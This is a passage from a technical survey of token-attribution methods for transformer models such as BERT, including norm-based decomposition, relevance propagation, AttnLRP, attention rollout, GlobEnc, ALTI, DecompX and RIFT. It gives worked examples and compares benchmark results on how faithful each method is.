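The pieces add up exactly to the output, but they don't show how the output would change if one were missing. Take the vector (3, 1, −1, −3) from the earlier LayerNorm example, and suppose that (2, 1, −1, −2) came from the residual connection and (1, 0, 0, −1) from attention. The first entry after normalisation is 1.342, of which the formula attributes 0.894 to the residual connection and 0.447 to attention. Without the attention piece, the standard deviation would fall from 2.236 to 1.581, and the first entry would still be 1.265. By that comparison, attention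 contributed only 0.077. Any method that holds LayerNorm's scale constant leaves out this change in the standard deviation.

The split lets Kobayashi and colleagues measure how much of a position's output comes from other positions. They divide the length of everything that came from elsewhere by the sum of that length and the length of what came from the position itself. The result, the mixing ratio, depends heavily on which steps the calculation includes. These are the averages for BERT on Wikipedia text:

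| Steps included | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights, values and output projection | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% |
| Weights, values, output projection and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same with LayerNorm | 18.8% |

Judged by attention weights alone, nearly everything at a position comes from other positions, but that share falls below a fifth when the whole attention block is included. Attention produces much shorter vectors than those the residual connection carries, partly because so much of the weight goes to short vectors like the separator's. LayerNorm lowers the share a little more, probably because its learned scale shrinks the entries where attention contributes most. Attention rollout makes the same assumption about the residual connection as the third row, so it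 overstates the mixing in an average layer.

The pattern held on SST reviews and across 32 models, although the ratio was 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest. These models were pretrained but not fine-tuned for classification. A classifier has to collect its evidence at the CLS position, so mixing may well be stronger there. Even in the pretrained BERT, the ratio reached 61.3% for some tokens. A small amount of mixing per layer can also add up to a lot over twelve layers.

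### Why the feed-forward network is hard to split

If we hold the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale constant, the layer's output up to this point is a sum. But the feed-forward network applies GELU to sums, and the GELU of a sum isn't the sum of the GELUs of its terms.

Suppose one unit in the network receives 2 from the piece that belongs to "wonderful" and −1 from the piece that belongs to "film". Its output is GELU(1) = 0.841. There are several ways to divide this number between the two words:

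| Way of dividing | "wonderful" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU of each piece separately | 1.954 | −0.159 | 1.796 |
| Change when the piece is deleted | 1.000 | −1.113 | −0.113 |
| Gradient × input | 2.167 | −1.083 | 1.083 |
| In proportion to the pieces | 1.683 | −0.841 | 0.841 |

Only the proportional division adds up to the output, and it does so because we defined it that way. Nothing in the function makes it the right division. It also assigns shares much larger than the output when the pieces nearly cancel. With pieces of 2 and −1.99, the unit's output is about 0.005, but "wonderful" gets about 1.01 and "film" about −1.00.

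The 2021 analysis stops before the feed-forward network. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the analysis to that network, its residual connection and its LayerNorm. The network moves no information between positions, but it can change how much each word already mixed into a position contributes to that position's representation.

### Relevance rules that hold terms constant

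The norm-based methods describe a layer's output vector and take no account of the class score, which is where relevance propagation starts. For a linear layer yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, its standard rule is the proportional division described earlier:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) R(yⱼ)

The fractions for each output add up to 1, so the total stays the same. Attention and LayerNorm aren't linear, but Ali and colleagues treat them as linear for the explanation.

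For attention, they treat the weights as constants. The value matrix counts as a separate linear layer, which leaves yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, and the standard rule becomes

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ) R(yᵢ)

applied to each entry of the vectors. For LayerNorm, they treat the division by the standard deviation as multiplication by a constant. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, and with N entries the rule is

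R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N)) R(yⱼ)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Nobody has to program these rules, because they are equal to gradient × input with a small change to the backward pass. In gradient × input, the relevance of an output is R(yᵢ) = yᵢ ∂s/∂yᵢ, where s is the class score. The denominator in the attention rule is just yᵢ, so the two cancel and leave

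R(xⱼ) = xⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ ∂s/∂yᵢ

The sum on the right is the gradient of s with respect to xⱼ when the attention weights are constant. The same argument works for LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues apply PyTorch's detach function to the attention weights and the standard deviation, then run ordinary gradient × input. Detaching makes the backward pass treat these values as constants and doesn't change the prediction.

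In the earlier two-word example, this gives the scores in the row with the attention weights held constant, which summed to the output. For the vector (3, 1, −1, −3), with the first normalised entry, 1.342, as the score, the LayerNorm rule gives 1.006, −0.112, 0.112 and 0.335. These also sum to 1.342, whereas the plain gradient × input scores summed to zero.

The two rules split the attention block in the same way as the 2021 norm-based analysis, because both approaches hold the same two things constant. Kobayashi and colleagues then measure each piece's length, while relevance propagation takes the piece's dot product with the gradient at the block's output, so a piece counts only to the extent that it changes the class score, and its contribution can be negative. The norm-based pieces also include the constants b_V, which gradient × input leaves out.

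### Results of the constant-term rules

These are the repaired rules that brought the sums close to the class score in the earlier conservation test. Ali and colleagues also tested the ranking in two ways. The first test, described earlier, restores the words of a blanked-out text, starting with the most relevant, and a higher score is better. The second replaces words with "unknown" tokens, starting with the least relevant, and measures the squared change in the model's output, so a lower score is better.

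| | SST, restoring | IMDb, restoring | SST, removing | IMDb, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| LayerNorm scale constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

The LayerNorm rule accounts for most of the improvement. On its own, the attention rule helped only slightly in the restoring test on SST and hurt slightly on IMDb, though it helped more in the removing test. With both rules, the method beat every alternative in both tests on all nine datasets, including two with graphs instead of text. It also took about 30% less time per SST review than gradient × input, because the detached terms need no gradients.

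Ali and colleagues then used the method to look for shortcuts in a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained on SST. They found that names affected the predicted sentiment. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed it most strongly towards positive, and "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" towards negative. Male and female names showed no consistent difference overall.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the early implementations of this version had no relevance rule for the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network. These implementations passed the ordinary gradient through the function, which doesn't conserve total relevance. The usual fix is the identity rule, which passes the relevance of GELU's output unchanged to its input z. The linear layer below then divides that relevance in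 proportion to the terms that sum to z, as in the last row of the GELU table. Detaching the ratio GELU(z)/z from the gradient computation has the same effect.

### What holding the attention weights constant costs

When attention weights are treated as constant, relevance passes only through the value path. A token that matters because it changes where a head attends receives no relevance for that effect.

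A token can change the output through its key, even when its value is zero. Suppose the CLS position puts a weight of 0.6 on the separator, 0.3 on "wonderful" and 0.1 on "film", and their values are 0, 2 and −1. The output is 0.5. If we remove the separator, the softmax gives the other two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 1.25. The separator cut the output by more than half, but the rule gives it a score of zero because its value is zero.

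A token can also change where a head attends through the query. In the review "dull plot but wonderful cast", an earlier layer might use "but" to change the CLS vector so that the next layer's CLS query matches words after "but". Without "but", the head would have attended to "dull". The rule credits "wonderful" for what the head picks up and gives "but" no credit for redirecting the head. "But" can still get a score for the content its own vector adds, which may be very little. People who mark reasons for a sentiment label may well skip "but" too, so this gap can make an attribution look more plausible.

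### AttnLRP

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights. It still treats the scale in LayerNorm as constant, applies the identity rule to the feed-forward network's nonlinear function, and adds two rules for attention.

The rule for products gives each factor half. If z = a × b, then a and b each receive half of z's relevance. Attention multiplies weights by values, so half of the relevance goes to the values and half to the weights. The relevance of each weight then has to pass back through the softmax to the logits. For a logit zᵢ with weight aᵢ, the rule is

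R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ))

A logit is itself a product of a query and a key, so each of these receives half of what arrives.

Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is the same as gradient × input for that step, and note that it doesn't conserve the total. In the two-word example, the attention weights receive 0.929 of the 1.858 output, but only 0.203 reaches the logits. Arras and colleagues, who belong to the same research group as AttnLRP's inventors, compare the missing relevance to the relevance that a constant absorbs in a linear layer. The softmax gives equal weights even when all the logits are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the logits. This defence is reasonable, but the missing relevance still means that AttnLRP's scores are not shares of the whole class score. In the same example, "film" gets a small positive score, as it did with gradient × input.

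Like other forms of relevance propagation, AttnLRP gives scores that depend on how the software arranges a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three factors get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also tests a small image classifier trained with attention but no softmax, in which the order of the matrix products doesn't affect the result. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax fixes the order in BERT, so the problem doesn't arise in the same form there, but these examples show that splitting relevance evenly between factors is a convention.

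### Constant weights or AttnLRP?

Whether AttnLRP's extra coverage helps is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. You and colleagues compared both sets of rules on BERT classifiers for SST and IMDb. They masked each token in turn, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated these changes with the attributions:

| | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |
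| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Holding the attention weights constant did much better than using AttnLRP's softmax rule on SST and about equally well on IMDb. This is surprising because masking a token also changes how much attention the remaining tokens get, so the benchmark includes an effect that constant weights leave out. The most likely explanation is that this effect matters but AttnLRP's softmax rule estimates it badly. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the actual logits, which may poorly predict the effect of removing a token. The rule hurt results most in the middle and later layers.

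The benchmark is also limited because it removes one token at a time. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either may change little. When You et al. instead removed tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and behind on IMDb (6.36 against 6.75).

Arras and colleagues got a different result with grammar. Their models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, in sentences where at least one noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. BERT chose correctly 97% of the time, which would be hard without using the subject, so a faithful attribution should rank the subject highly. They counted how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to it:

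| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights constant | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP did better than constant weights on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. On BERT, the size of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP, although it ignores the input vector and isn't designed to sum to any particular quantity. For sentiment classifiers, the more relevant result is the one on SST, where constant weights did better.

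*HiLRP* (2026), for vision transformers, keeps the even split for products but holds gates and the normalising denominators in both softmax and LayerNorm constant. Its rules cover four basic operations, so a new attention design built from those operations needs no new rules derived for it.

### Layer-wise integrated gradients

Relevance rules replace the nonlinear parts of a layer with something simpler. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) instead applies integrated gradients within each layer in two stages, then combines them.

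For one head and one output position, the attention stage moves all the hidden states along a straight line from a baseline to their actual states. The output to explain must be a single number, so Suzuki and colleagues use the distance the head's output vector has moved from its starting point. Integrated gradients divides this distance among the input positions, and dividing each result by the total gives shares that add up to 1. The queries and keys change along with the values, so the shares include each position's effect through the attention weights.

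The feed-forward stage starts from the outputs of the twelve heads at one position and ends at that position's hidden state after the layer. It covers the output projection, both LayerNorms and the feed-forward network, and gives each head a share in the same way. To get the share of input position i in output position j, the method multiplies along each route and adds up over the heads:

share(i → j) = Σₕ attention share(i → j in head h) × feed-forward share(head h → j)

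If a layer had two heads with feed-forward shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and "wonderful" had attention shares of 0.7 and 0.2 in those heads, its combined share would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5. The combined shares of all tokens again add up to 1.

Suzuki and colleagues checked the combination against integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once. On 1,700 English sentences, they computed the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares for every position in every layer of BERT. The distance depended mostly on the whole-layer baseline. The smallest distance was 0.769 when that baseline was zero vectors, and 0.214 when it started every position at the output position's own hidden state. Changing the baseline in the feed-forward stage changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

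The lower figure doesn't mean the second baseline is better, and Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines. Under the second baseline, the output position's own hidden state stays fixed, so its share is always zero in both lists. According to the norm-based analysis, that position supplies most of the attention block's output, so the two calculations agree more closely partly because both leave out the largest contributor.

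The residual connection probably explains the larger distance too. The feed-forward stage moves only the head outputs and keeps the residual connection's vector fixed, so the combined shares leave out what that vector contributes. The whole-layer calculation with a zero baseline moves the vector as well and credits its contribution to the position itself. When Suzuki and colleagues filled in an estimated share for the output position in the attention stage, the distance under the second baseline rose from 0.214 to 0.239.

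The method also requires a lot of computation because it needs a separate integral for every head and output position. Suzuki and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool. Like the norms, it measures how far a vector moves, but not whether the movement favours a class.

### Terms kept, approximated and dropped

In the table, "approximated" means a method replaces the step with its slope at the actual input or holds part of it constant. The feed-forward column includes the feed-forward network's own residual connection and LayerNorm.

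| Method | Values and output projection | Weight path | Residual connection around attention | LayerNorm after attention | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Norm-based analysis, 2020 | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Norm-based analysis, 2021 | kept | dropped | kept | approximated (constant scale) | dropped |
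| Gradient × input | kept | approximated (slope) | kept | approximated (slope) | approximated (slope) |
| Relevance rules of Ali and colleagues | kept | dropped | kept | approximated (constant scale) | approximated (slope) |
| AttnLRP | kept, with half the credit | approximated (even split, slope of the softmax) | kept | approximated (constant scale) | approximated (identity rule) |
| Layer-wise integrated gradients, combined | kept | kept | dropped | kept | kept |

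## From single layers to the whole model

A norm-based analysis of the top layer can show that the CLS position takes most of its new content from the position of "wonderful". To turn this into a score for the word, we also need to know which input words have contributed to the vector at the "wonderful" position before the top layer.

### How much the positions mix

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing with gradients. For each hidden state in a pretrained BERT, they computed the rates of change with respect to every input embedding, took the overall size of those rates for each input token, and divided by the total. The results are shares that add up to 1. These are the shares for 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, with 58 tokens on average:

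| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, the word "film" would typically account for only about a tenth of the hidden state at its own position. That is still far more than the 1.7% it would account for if all 58 tokens contributed equally.

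These figures suggest much more mixing than the 18.8% per layer in the norm-based analysis. Part of the gap arises because the norm-based ratio sums the vectors from all other positions before measuring the length, so they can partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues measure each token's contribution separately and then add the sizes, so 57 small contributions make a large total. Their gradients also include the weight path and the feed-forward network, which the norm-based analysis leaves out.

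Even after heavy mixing, a hidden state that depends mostly on other words can still identify its own input word, such as "film". Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer hidden states back to the input embeddings, then looked for the closest token in the same text. This recovered the right token 93% of the time.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared each head's attention weights with the same kind of gradient shares, computed both for the hidden states entering the head and for the original input tokens. Across 1,800 sentence pairs, the weights had a correlation above 0.85 with the hidden-state shares in 90% of heads. Their correlation with the input-token shares fell quickly with depth. It was below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median head was below 0.25 in the last four layers. These results support the earlier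 warning against reading top-layer attention as a score for words.

Heads that attend mostly to the separator illustrate the difference. Pascual and colleagues found that the separator's hidden state in the middle layers depends on the whole text, so a head that reads it takes in general context. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the separator contributes little, because gradient shares measure where a contribution comes from, not how large it is.

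### Attention rollout and attention flow

The simplest way to trace attention back to the input is to multiply the attention weights of successive layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call this attention rollout. Write Aₗ for the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over the heads, where row i contains the weights that position i puts on every position. Rollout averages this matrix with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results from the bottom layer upwards:

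Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R₁ = Â₁, and Rₗ = ÂₗRₗ₋₁ for the layers above

The CLS row of the top layer's R has one score per input token, and the scores add up to 1. Each score is the sum of the weights of all paths from the CLS position down through the layers to that token. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

A two-layer model and a three-token text are enough to show how this works. The tokens are CLS, a word r from the human rationale, and another word s (not the class score s used earlier). In the top layer, the CLS position attends only to r. In the bottom layer, r attends only to s, and the CLS position attends only to itself. The other attention weights don't affect the result.

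Top-layer attention gives r a score of 1 and s a score of 0, although r's position already contains content from s. In rollout, half of the CLS position's weight in the top layer stays there and half goes to r's position. In the bottom layer, the half at CLS stays there, and the other half splits equally between r and s, so each receives a quarter.

| | CLS | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
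| Rollout without the residual term | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rollout with the residual connection at 80% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the residual term, s gets all the attribution, because r's position keeps none of its own input. With the term, r and s score in proportion to the weights of the residual connection and attention. They tie if the weights are equal, but r scores four times as much as s if the residual connection counts for 80%. The norm-based analysis puts the residual connection's share at roughly 80% in an average layer of BERT, so rollout's fixed weight of 50% can distort the comparison between words as well as the total amount of mixing.

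Attention flow (last row) treats the same weights as pipe capacities. A token's score is the largest possible flow between it and the CLS position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe also share its capacity. In the example, the narrowest pipe on the way to each token has a capacity of 0.5, so all three tokens score 0.5. Each score is calculated separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. Computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

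Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and attention flow on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with attention flow, compared with 0.29 for raw attention in the top layer. With input gradients as the reference, the correlations were 0.54 for rollout, 0.61 for attention flow and 0.46 for raw attention.

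The result was much weaker for sentiment. On 100 SST reviews with a fine-tuned DistilBERT, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for attention flow and 0.09 for raw attention. The verb task depends mostly on one noun, which probably makes it easier for any method that follows attention.

Rollout also relies on the attention weights being meaningful, which is doubtful for long texts. A head in BERT averages value vectors of 64 numbers. When a text has more than 65 tokens, some of these vectors are combinations of others, so weight can shift between tokens without changing the average. Brunner and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of weights then give exactly the same output. Rollout would score these sets differently even though the classifier's prediction is the same. This matters for full-length film reviews, but most SST reviews are too short to be affected.

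### GlobEnc and ALTI

Two later methods keep rollout's multiplication but replace the attention weights with better scores for each layer. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the 2021 norm-based decomposition of the attention block, which ends with the first LayerNorm. It adds the residual connection around the feed-forward network and the second LayerNorm. It leaves out the feed-forward network's own output, except for its effect on the standard deviation in the second LayerNorm. The score for each pair of positions is the length of the resulting vector, and GlobEnc multiplies the matrices of these scores across layers. It doesn't need rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual connection, because the vectors already include that connection.

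To see which steps matter, Modarressi and colleagues added them one at a time and compared the final scores with gradient × input on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Their version of gradient × input takes the length of each token's vector of products instead of the sum, so it has no sign. The table shows average rank correlations for film reviews (SST), inference between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain), all with multiplication across the layers:

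| Layer scores | SST | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual connection at a fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured share for the residual connection | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, residual connection at a fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
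| The same with the first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The first row is standard rollout, which ranks the words slightly the wrong way round on SST. Most of the improvement comes from including the value vectors and using the actual size of the residual connection.

Covering more of a layer does not always improve an attribution. In the sixth row, surprisingly, adding a step that the network performs ruins the agreement. Modarressi and colleagues found that both LayerNorms have a few extreme entries in their learned scales, and that these entries tend to counteract each other. Including only the first LayerNorm probably introduces a distortion that the second would mostly undo.

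On SST, multiplying across all twelve layers also raised the correlation between GlobEnc's scores and gradient × input to 0.77, from 0.41 for the vector lengths in layer 12 alone. This is good evidence that a single layer isn't enough, but weaker evidence that GlobEnc is faithful, because gradient × input has known faults as an attribution method and neither set of scores can show whether a word counted for or against the predicted class.

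Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, change how the layer scores are defined. Their method, ALTI, uses the same decomposition of the attention block and stops there, without the feed-forward network or the second LayerNorm. Instead of a vector's length, it measures how close the vector comes to the block's whole output. If yᵢ is the output at position i and tᵢⱼ is the piece that comes from position j, the score before normalisation is

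max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total over all positions gives shares. Ferrando and colleagues avoid the ordinary length for two reasons. It ignores direction, and because it squares every entry, a few entries with unusually large values can dominate it.

Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (3, 1) from "wonderful", (2, 0) from "truly" and (−2, 0) from "film". Measured by ordinary length, "truly" and "film" both score 2. In ALTI, the output has a size of 4 and the three pieces are at distances of 0, 2 and 6 from it. Subtracting each distance from 4 gives scores of 4, 2 and −2. The negative score reflects that "film" pulls the output the other way, but ALTI replaces it with zero, which is also the score a piece that adds nothing would get. The shares are therefore 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

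### DecompX

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce each vector to a single number before moving to the next layer. This discards information that the next layer uses. Suppose that in the three-token example, r's position holds the vector (1, 3) after the bottom layer, made up of (2, 1) from r and (−1, 2) from s. The two pieces have the same length, so multiplying lengths gives r and s equal scores whatever the top layer does. If the top layer passes this vector to the CLS position unchanged, and the classification head uses only the first entry, the vector adds 1 to the class score, with 2 coming from r and −1 from s.

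Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid the problem by keeping the vectors. They write every hidden state as a sum of pieces, one for each input token k:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ₍ₖ₎

At the input, each position has only its own piece. Each layer then transforms the pieces with the same operations it applies to the hidden states. In attention, position i sums the pieces of token k from all positions, using the actual attention weights and the learned matrices. The residual connection adds the old pieces to the new ones, and LayerNorm rescales all of them by the standard deviation of the full sum.

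In the feed-forward network, DecompX multiplies each piece of a unit's full input z by GELU(z)/z. As in the earlier GELU example, this divides the output proportionally, so the pieces still add up to it. The learned constants belong to no token, so DecompX divides each constant among the pieces in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each piece. This rule is a convention, but some such rule is needed for the pieces to add up.

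At the top, the classification head turns the pieces at the CLS position into one signed number per token and class. For each class, these numbers add up to the class score.

Apart from the constants, DecompX computes the same thing as relevance propagation with fixed attention weights, a fixed LayerNorm scale and the identity rule, if both start from the same input vectors. Both replace the network with the same linear map, but DecompX sends the tokens' pieces forwards through it, while relevance propagation sends a gradient backwards. Because the attention weights are fixed, neither method gives words credit for redirecting attention.

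The forward direction shows which tokens make up every hidden state along the way, but it takes a lot of computation and memory because each position has to carry one vector for every token in the text. Ferreira and colleagues could not use DecompX or ALTI on full-length film reviews because the runs took too long or exceeded the GPU's memory, even with batches of two texts.

The following table compares the methods. All of them take the attention weights as given and leave out the weight path.

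| Method | Parts of the layer used | Passed from layer to layer | Signed score for a class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | attention weights, residual connection at a fixed half | a number per pair of positions | no |
| GlobEnc | values, output projection, both residual connections, both LayerNorms | a length per pair of positions | no |
| ALTI | values, output projection, residual connection and LayerNorm after attention | a closeness score per pair of positions | no |
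| DecompX | all parts, including the feed-forward network, plus the classification head | a vector per token at each position | yes |

### How the global methods compare

Methods that use more than attention weights do better in deletion tests. Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with rollout and several gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. ALTI had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency for every model and dataset. Its lead was small on short SST reviews, where most methods find the important words, and clear on the longer IMDb and Yelp reviews. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX does better than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods.

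Both of these results come from the methods' inventors, but Ferreira and colleagues found much the same with a RoBERTa-style classifier for SST. DecompX and ALTI did best on both measures, ahead of rollout, gradient × input and top-layer attention. The methods also differ in how well they match human rationales. Of the rationale AUCs quoted earlier for ordinary SST classifiers, ALTI's was the highest, at 59.0, and rollout's the lowest, at 27.9. ALTI and rollout both trace attributions through every layer, so two global methods can give very different results on the same classifiers.

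The ranking also depends on the type of model. Arras and colleagues added a method called ALTI-Logit to their verb-agreement test, in which a good attribution should rank the verb's subject highly. ALTI-Logit splits the score of the predicted word into contributions from each layer's attention block and feed-forward network. It traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens by multiplying ALTI's matrices, but leaves the feed-forward contributions at the layer where they arise. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

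| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

ALTI-Logit was clearly best on GPT-2 but no better than either form of relevance propagation on Llama, perhaps partly because it gave a lot of weight to Llama's beginning-of-text token. Arras and colleagues did not run it on BERT, because the method assumes that LayerNorm comes before each part of the layer, and BERT puts it after. The test measures agreement with a grammatical annotation, without changing the input.

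A practical application gives similarly mixed results. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts for large language models by scoring the tokens with a small BERT and deleting the lowest-ranked ones. With half of the tokens deleted, Llama 3 8B classified texts with 92.1% accuracy when GlobEnc scored the tokens and 86.8% when DecompX did. On mathematical reasoning, DecompX did better, with 26.5% against 14.6% for GlobEnc, but both were far below the 78.6% with full prompts. Because one model scores the tokens and another reads the prompt, these results are better evidence of which tokens are useful in general than of whether either method is faithful.

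### Token position in decoder models

The least favourable evidence on rollout and attention flow comes from decoders, text-generating models in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tested both methods on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Its 576 test prompts each asked for a single letter or word that the prompt contained, such as the letter listed next to "river" or the answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph.

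Jin and colleagues replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, with a random token of a similar kind and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They did this twice per token and averaged the size of the two changes. Across nine sets of prompts, the average rank correlation with these changes ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 for rollout and from −0.12 to 0.19 for attention flow.

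Attention flow and rollout mostly tracked token position, which was almost unrelated to the measured effects. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Rollout scores also tended to be higher for early tokens, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.91 with closeness to the answer position.

Jin and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A path from an input token to the answer position has one step per layer, and in a decoder each step must stay at the same position or move to a later one. For a token d positions before the answer, in a model with L layers, the number of paths is the binomial coefficient

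N = C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

A three-layer model has one path from the answer position itself, and 3, 6 and 10 paths from the tokens one, two and three positions back. A 28-layer model has 28 paths from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

If all the weights were equal, rollout scores would be proportional to the number of paths. Attention flow scores would be proportional to d + 1, because attention flow counts only the capacity that separate paths can use at the same time. Under either method, an early token would score higher than later ones even if the model did not use its content.

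Real attention weights are far from equal, so the argument shows only a tendency, which some decoders may not follow. But the data fit it well. When Jin and colleagues computed rollout on only the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, it gave higher scores to tokens near the answer, with a correlation of 0.59. With all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66. The effect on attention flow was also weaker in Llama than in Qwen3, though still strong.

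Their own method, RIFT, scores a token by its best single path. It uses the same weights as rollout, adds up 1/weight along each path, and takes the inverse of the smallest total. A weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so a single weak step almost rules a path out. If all weights were equal, every token would get the same score, however many paths it has. In the three-token example, RIFT gives CLS a score of 0.33 and both words 0.25. Rollout gives the same ranking because each token in this example has only one path.

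On the test prompts, RIFT's scores had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the replacement effects. Jin and colleagues estimate that even a perfect score would reach only about 0.86 to 0.91 because the measured effects are noisy, so RIFT still has room to improve. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, while the effects of two different replacements of the same token had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that one path is enough because the relevant content travels through a few strong connections. For the token that contained the answer, the best path moved between positions exactly once in at least 94% of prompts.

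The tasks probably help here, because the model only has to find one item and copy it. A sentiment classifier often has to combine several words, such as "dull", "but" and "wonderful", and the best single path to each word might not rank them correctly.

### Why the result may not hold for encoder classifiers

The path-counting argument depends on the rule that positions can't attend to later ones. In BERT, every position can attend to all positions in every layer, so the number of paths from the CLS position is the same for every input token, and early words don't gain an advantage from having more paths. With 12 layers and the six positions of "a truly wonderful film", there are 6¹¹, or about 363 million, paths to each token. If all attention weights were equal, rollout would give the four words identical scores, but a trained encoder may still attend more to some positions than to others.

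Abnar and Zuidema had already warned in 2020 that both methods would favour the first tokens in a decoder unless one corrected for how many positions can attend to each token. All their experiments used encoders. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions and did not test any encoders.

Rollout's poor results on BERT classifiers therefore need a different explanation. They may come from its use of attention weights and a fixed half for the residual connection. In the GlobEnc comparison, replacing these with vector lengths and the actual residual connection raised the correlation on SST from −0.24 to 0.73.

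## How an attribution becomes a training penalty

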